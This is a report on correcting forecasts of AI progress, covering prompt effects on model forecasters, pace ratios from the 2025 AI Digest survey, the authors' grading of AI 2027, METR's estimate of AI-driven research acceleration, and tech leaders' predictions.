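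A model's instructions could affect its forecasts too. In the spring contest, the standard prompt for Metaculus's own systems included the line "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sensible advice for most news questions, but it could lower forecasts of a fast-growing quantity. Metaculus didn't publish separate results for AI questions, so the effect of the advice on those forecasts is unknown.

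Telling a model to avoid a bias seems to achieve little. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts with four models from 2024 on 100 yes-or-no questions about general events. No prompt improved accuracy significantly. Warning the models against anchoring changed the Brier score by 0.001, and telling them to use Bayesian reasoning, a formal way of updating probabilities, made it worse by 0.03. Merrill and colleagues likewise found that adding "the current trend may or may not continue" to the prompt did not improve forecasts of COVID-19 cases or hyperinflation.

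Combining people with AI would help most if their mistakes cancelled. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared people's errors with AI's on forecasting and social-science questions and found them positively correlated. Asking the AI to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Byun and Wilder also prove that the correlation matters more when people don't know how good the AI is. Someone who knows exactly how the AI's errors behave can benefit from any new information it adds. Without that knowledge, a person can be sure of a benefit only if the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or tend to offset each other, or if the AI is informative enough, and the person's own forecast noisy enough, to outweigh the correlation.

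### A question form

The table combines the more promising of these methods into one form, using the AI Digest revenue question as an example. It assumes that the organisers had the corrected figures in December 2024.

| Step | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Show the past series, with a date for every value | $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, after 3.1-fold growth in a year; linear and logarithmic graphs | Graphs tested, with conflicting results; dating the values is inference |
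| Ask for a date | When will revenue reach $30 billion? | Tested on students with an imaginary epidemic |
| Ask for a growth rate | How many months will revenue take to double? | Giving people a doubling time is tested; asking them for one is inference |
| Ask for levels, furthest date first | Revenue at the end of 2026, then at the end of 2025, with 80% intervals | The order is tested on students with straight and wavy lines |
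| Show the baseline and ask for a reason for any large departure | Growth at the 2024 rate gives $19.8 billion at the end of 2025. What will change? | Inference |

The tests in the right-hand column covered each part separately and did not use AI questions, so the combination is inference too.

Asking for the same forecast in three ways lets respondents notice inconsistencies in their answers. Someone who expects $16 billion at the end of 2025 and $30 billion by the middle of 2026 is predicting that revenue will double in under seven months during 2026, after taking nine months to double in 2025. They may have a reason for expecting the acceleration, but more likely they haven't compared the two answers.

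People see the baseline last so that it doesn't anchor everything else. Organisers should keep the answers from before and after people see it, so they can later score both and find out whether seeing it helped.

A respondent who began with the survey's median of $16 billion would have seen in the final step that this meant 2.5-fold growth, slower than the year before. If they had no reason to expect a slowdown, they would have raised their forecast to about $20 billion. The outcome was $30.4 billion, so the form would have removed about a third of the error on a logarithmic scale.

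People should have to justify forecasts both above and below the baseline, because questioning only the low ones would push forecasts up. A respondent could have justified going above the revenue baseline by extrapolating the two companies' revenue separately. On SWE-bench Verified, the faulty problems would have been a good reason to go below the baseline.

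## Correcting for past misses without overshooting

A forecaster who has scored old forecasts can use the results to adjust new ones. The simplest correction multiplies the forecast change by the average pace ratio of past forecasts, *R̄*:

*g*(*f*′) = *g*(*x*₀) + *R̄* × (*g*(*f*) − *g*(*x*₀))

Here *f* is the original forecast, *f*′ is the corrected one, and *g* is the scale on which progress is roughly a straight line. If past quantities moved 1.5 times as far on that scale as a forecaster expected, a new forecast that revenue will double becomes a forecast that it will grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

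Planners of large construction projects adjust their budgets in a similar way. In Britain, they add a percentage to a new railway's estimated cost, based on how far earlier railways went over budget. They have dozens of finished projects to learn from, and new railways are much like old ones. AI forecasters, by contrast, have only a few years of scored forecasts, and the technology changed a lot in that time.

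### A test on the 2025 survey

The AI Digest survey provides a small test of correcting for past misses. In the table, the median forecast for each of six quantities is adjusted by the geometric mean of the other five pace ratios. The starting values, forecasts and outcomes come from Epoch AI, and the corrections were calculated for this report.

| Quantity | Mean ratio of the other five | Original forecast | Corrected forecast | Outcome |
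|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 1.09 | 62% | 64% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 1.17 | 60% | 66% | 72.6% |
| Revenue | 1.14 | $16bn | $19bn | $30.4bn |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.34 | 88% | 93% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | 1.24 | 40% | 61% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 1.23 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.13 |

The correction improves the first three forecasts and worsens the other three. It does little to improve the Cybench forecast, which needed the most correction, and it turns an almost perfect FrontierMath forecast into one that is 20 points too high. Across all six, the typical error in the expected pace grows slightly, from a factor of 1.36 to 1.40.

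The correction fails because the ratios vary too much. Let *m* be the mean of their natural logarithms and *s*² the variance. The average squared error is *m*² + *s*² without a correction and *s*²(*n*/(*n* − 1))² with a correction learned from the other *n* − 1 questions, which is 1.44*s*² for six questions. The correction therefore helps only if *m*² is larger than 0.44*s*². In this survey, *m*² is 0.033 and 0.44*s*² is 0.047. Applying half the correction gives about the same average error as applying none.

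The result also depends on which questions are included. The mean ratio for these six quantities is 1.20, but adding the survey's question on public concern about technology, which has a ratio of 0.2, lowers the mean to 0.94. Forecasters following the rule would then lower every forecast slightly.

Forecasting faster progress in general didn't improve accuracy in 2025 either. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, but they were no more accurate than the rest.

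### Many misses from one surprise

Even if the six ratios were independent, which they aren't, the 95% interval for the true average would run from about 0.8 to 1.75, so the survey could not establish that forecasters were too low. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld rise and fall with scores on the other three benchmarks, perhaps because all five measure the same underlying ability. Epoch AI later looked for acceleration across several measures and attributed the speedup it found to reasoning models, which were just arriving when the survey opened.

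Revenue also depended partly on the new models being good at programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025, and it could not have sold so well otherwise.

A forecaster learns less from questions whose errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, six questions provide as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and 100 questions provide as much as just under two. Adding more benchmarks from the same year therefore helps very little, and a forecaster who wants to measure a lasting bias needs data from more years.

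Ajeya Cotra's record shows that correcting for past errors can make later forecasts worse. She registered her survey answers on 13 December 2024 and wrote in Planned Obsolescence a year later that she had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. She felt she had made the opposite errors in earlier years, underestimating benchmarks and overestimating practical usefulness, though she had no clear predictions from that time to check. Correcting for those earlier errors would have made her 2025 forecasts worse in both respects. Correcting her 2026 forecasts for the 2025 errors would have lowered her time-horizon forecast, which was already too low.

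A correction can also count the same surprise twice. A baseline fitted to 2025 data already includes the faster growth that reasoning models brought, so multiplying its forecast by the 2025 pace ratio would add that acceleration again. The ratio is useful only for forecasts made the same way as those that produced it, and methods can change. Todd, for example, had changed his by the end of 2025.

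### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

A correction can lower a forecast as well as raise it, and the most closely documented case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The scenario describes AI's development period by period from April 2025, with enough numbers for others to check it. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that after writing such a scenario, they wait, estimate how fast events are moving along its path, and then stretch or compress the rest of the timeline to match.

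They give each prediction a multiplier that works like the pace ratio. In the scenario, for example, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two or three months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, which is a little under half the predicted pace. Lifland later gave the figure as 44%.

The table shows some of the results Lifland and Kokotajlo published in February 2026. The ratio for SWE-bench Verified is a new calculation, made in log-odds from their scores.

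| Measure | Scenario | Reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading valuation of $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | About $20bn | Slightly above 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (from 72%) | 85% | 74.5% | 0.16 |
| 80% time horizon | Model's central path | METR's estimates | 1.04 |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | Rising through 2025 | Authors' estimate | 0.17 |

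The time-horizon result depends on which forecast is graded. A graph published with the scenario contained an error and showed faster growth than the model's central path. The pace was 0.66 when measured against that graph.

The lowest multipliers are also easy to misread. Some readers took the 0.17 to mean that AI was speeding up research far less than the scenario had predicted. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo replied that he and his co-authors had since decided that the effect started smaller than they had thought. Its growth was similar to what they had expected. Suppose forecasters believe a speedup is 10% and will reach 20%, when it is really 2% and reaches 12%. They are right about the growth, but a grader who measures from their 10% will find only a fifth of it.

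The graders had to weight 15 predictions to get an overall figure, and seven of these concerned computing power. Counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred to combine results within each category first, because they thought computing power was a weaker indicator of the pace of AI than direct measures of ability. This gave between 58% and 66%, which they summarised as roughly 65%.

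The July 2026 revision put the figure at about 75%, and Todd cites a range of 70% to 90% from a later update. He also points out that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

These percentages greatly affect the forecast dates. In a central version of the scenario's model, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, almost two years after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen in spring 2028, which agrees with the date in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At 75% it would happen in autumn 2027, and at 90% around June 2027.

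### The most likely path and the median

A pace below 100% doesn't prove that the scenario's authors expected too much, because the scenario followed their most likely path and their medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Kokotajlo's median for rapid, AI-driven progress had moved to 2028 before publication.

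They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, which also tends to produce a fast path. A writer who picks the most likely next step every time leaves out the delays that might occur at each step.

Suppose a path has five independent steps. Each most likely takes four months but has a median of six, because long delays are possible but very short waits aren't. Adding the most likely times gives 20 months, but with a typical skewed (lognormal) distribution, the median for the whole path is about 35. So even if every probability were exactly right, events would usually move at about 57% of the pace of a scenario written from the most likely times. Nobody knows how large this effect was for *AI 2027*, but it could account for much of the gap.

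### The November 2026 update

In early November, METR published evidence that one part of the scenario was happening ahead of schedule. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal test results, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

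METR estimated that a combined score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI assistance now accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. AI alone would therefore multiply the pace of progress by 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, they compared this with the *AI 2027* scenario by using a model to reproduce its trends. The modelled acceleration reached 1.7 around April 2027, five months later than METR's estimate implies.

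Less than three months earlier, even their own fastest forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of that size by November 2026. Slowing the whole scenario uniformly to 65% of its pace would have done no better, because it would have moved this acceleration from April 2027 to about May 2028, a year and a half after METR's estimate. In February, AI's effect on research had been among the measures furthest behind.

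The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that the overall speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If AI's share is 80% in every case, the acceleration due to AI ranges from about 1.1 to 2.5, and is about 1.3 with other companies' models. The 80% is also a guess, and outsiders can't check it well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

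Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company has reached this point when it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if it could have the world's best human team. When they required their model to match the 1.7 estimate for November, its median was February 2027. Requiring it also to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 gave a later date, because growth in the model would otherwise have been faster. Extrapolating employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028.

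Others think this revision went too far. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but is less comfortable with them in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He argues that extra computing power for experiments may have driven much of the speedup, since METR ruled out only faster growth in the computing power used for training. He adds that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon master everything else, because progress in other fields may have to wait for data that is slow to collect.

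Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and he thinks many of them were catching up on evidence they should have used months earlier, when AI companies were already describing the acceleration. Someone who ignores a trend for a year and then reacts strongly to a single report can quickly go from underestimating it to overestimating it.

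### What company leaders predicted

AI company leaders are the group whose forecasts most clearly need lowering. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026, it had settled five of the 11 predictions and judged that only one of those five had come true.

| Prediction | Made by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
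| AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Missed |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Missed |
| AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk (xAI) | Missed |
| Radiologists are obsolete by 2021 | Geoffrey Hinton (computer scientist) | Missed |
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI safety researcher) | Came true |

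Todd's verdict is much milder. His rule that "six months" means six to 18 gives the leaders a pace ratio between 0.33 and 1.

The two findings are compatible, because a prediction counts as "missed" whether it comes true three months late or never. Hinton's prediction was badly wrong, since the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. Altman's was arguably just early. AI agents struggled to attract many users in 2025, but by early February 2026 Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year.

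Todd's range is a reasonable correction for promises a few months ahead, but little evidence supports using it on longer ones. By 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted human-level AI within five years. Tripling that would give 15 years, but the original deadline hasn't passed, and nobody has a record of similar forecasts to work from. A blanket discount can also be wrong for particular claims. Eric Schmidt, a former Google CEO, was right about mathematics when most specialists were far too cautious.

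### Technical and social forecasts

Forecasters have more often expected too much when the outcome depends on how people and institutions respond. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves as they reasoned and later work as agents, and he gave a good estimate of the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024. But he also expected a large surge in AI propaganda, which was milder than he had feared, and an internet split into separate ideological networks, which did not happen.

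Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but in its scenario China merges its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, whereas the main Chinese companies still compete with one another.

According to Epoch AI, some of the AI Digest respondents who most overestimated public concern, with forecasts above 5%, thought that job losses and worries about safety would make AI a leading national issue. Forecasters on Metaculus and in the 2022 tournament also overestimated the number of research papers and the progress in removing carbon dioxide from the air.

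Revenue is the main exception. It depends on customers as well as technology, yet forecasters underestimated it, and it has exceeded even the forecast in *AI 2027*. One likely reason is that a company can buy an AI service within minutes, without waiting for a law, a new building or a change in public opinion. Effects on the whole economy take longer. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large changes in economic output or employment by now, and he finds they were right.

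Second Thoughts argued in spring 2026 that AI revenue was remarkably high for such a young technology but remarkably low given the capabilities that benchmark scores implied. If so, forecasters need separate corrections for benchmark scores, revenue and wider effects, because errors in opposite directions would offset each other in a single average.

### Checks before raising a forecast

Before raising a forecast, a forecaster should check whether the quantity has a ceiling. The correction in the table above moved SWE-bench Verified from 88% to 93%, which may be impossible if up to a tenth of the problems are faulty. Some respondents made a similar mistake on RE-Bench. The survey form gave a maximum score for each of its seven tasks, and these maximums average 1.82, but Epoch AI found that some respondents forecast higher scores. Most of them probably hadn't considered the limit.

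The next step is to look for a bottleneck, meaning something the trend needs that may not keep growing. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo slowed *AI 2027* to 65% of its original pace, which put the rise from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. More spending may also not have the expected effect. Greenblatt had found the case for very fast progress in 2025 compelling, but it relied partly on a large increase in reinforcement learning, which took place without causing any very large jumps.

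The right correction also depends on how the examples of past misses were selected. People remember the MATH benchmark and the Millennium Prize Problems because the forecasting errors were so large. Suppose forecasts are unbiased, and their pace ratios vary as much as the six in the AI Digest survey. Among 20 such forecasts, the largest ratio will typically be about 2, close to the result for Cybench. Someone who knew only about that question would conclude that forecasters expect half the progress that occurs. AI Forecast Ledger selects the loudest predictions, which probably has the opposite effect, since bold claims attract attention and often fail. A fair correction uses every question from a survey or tournament.

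A forecaster can also widen the interval as well as move the median. The six ratios average 1.20 but vary so much that, even if they are independent, an 80% interval for the next one runs from about 0.7 to 2. A forecast that revenue will triple would become a median of 3.7-fold growth, with an interval from 2.2-fold to 8.7-fold. The survey gives only weak evidence that the median should rise but strong evidence that forecasts can miss by a wide margin, so the interval is more informative than the median. Many respondents needed wider intervals on revenue whether or not they raised their medians.
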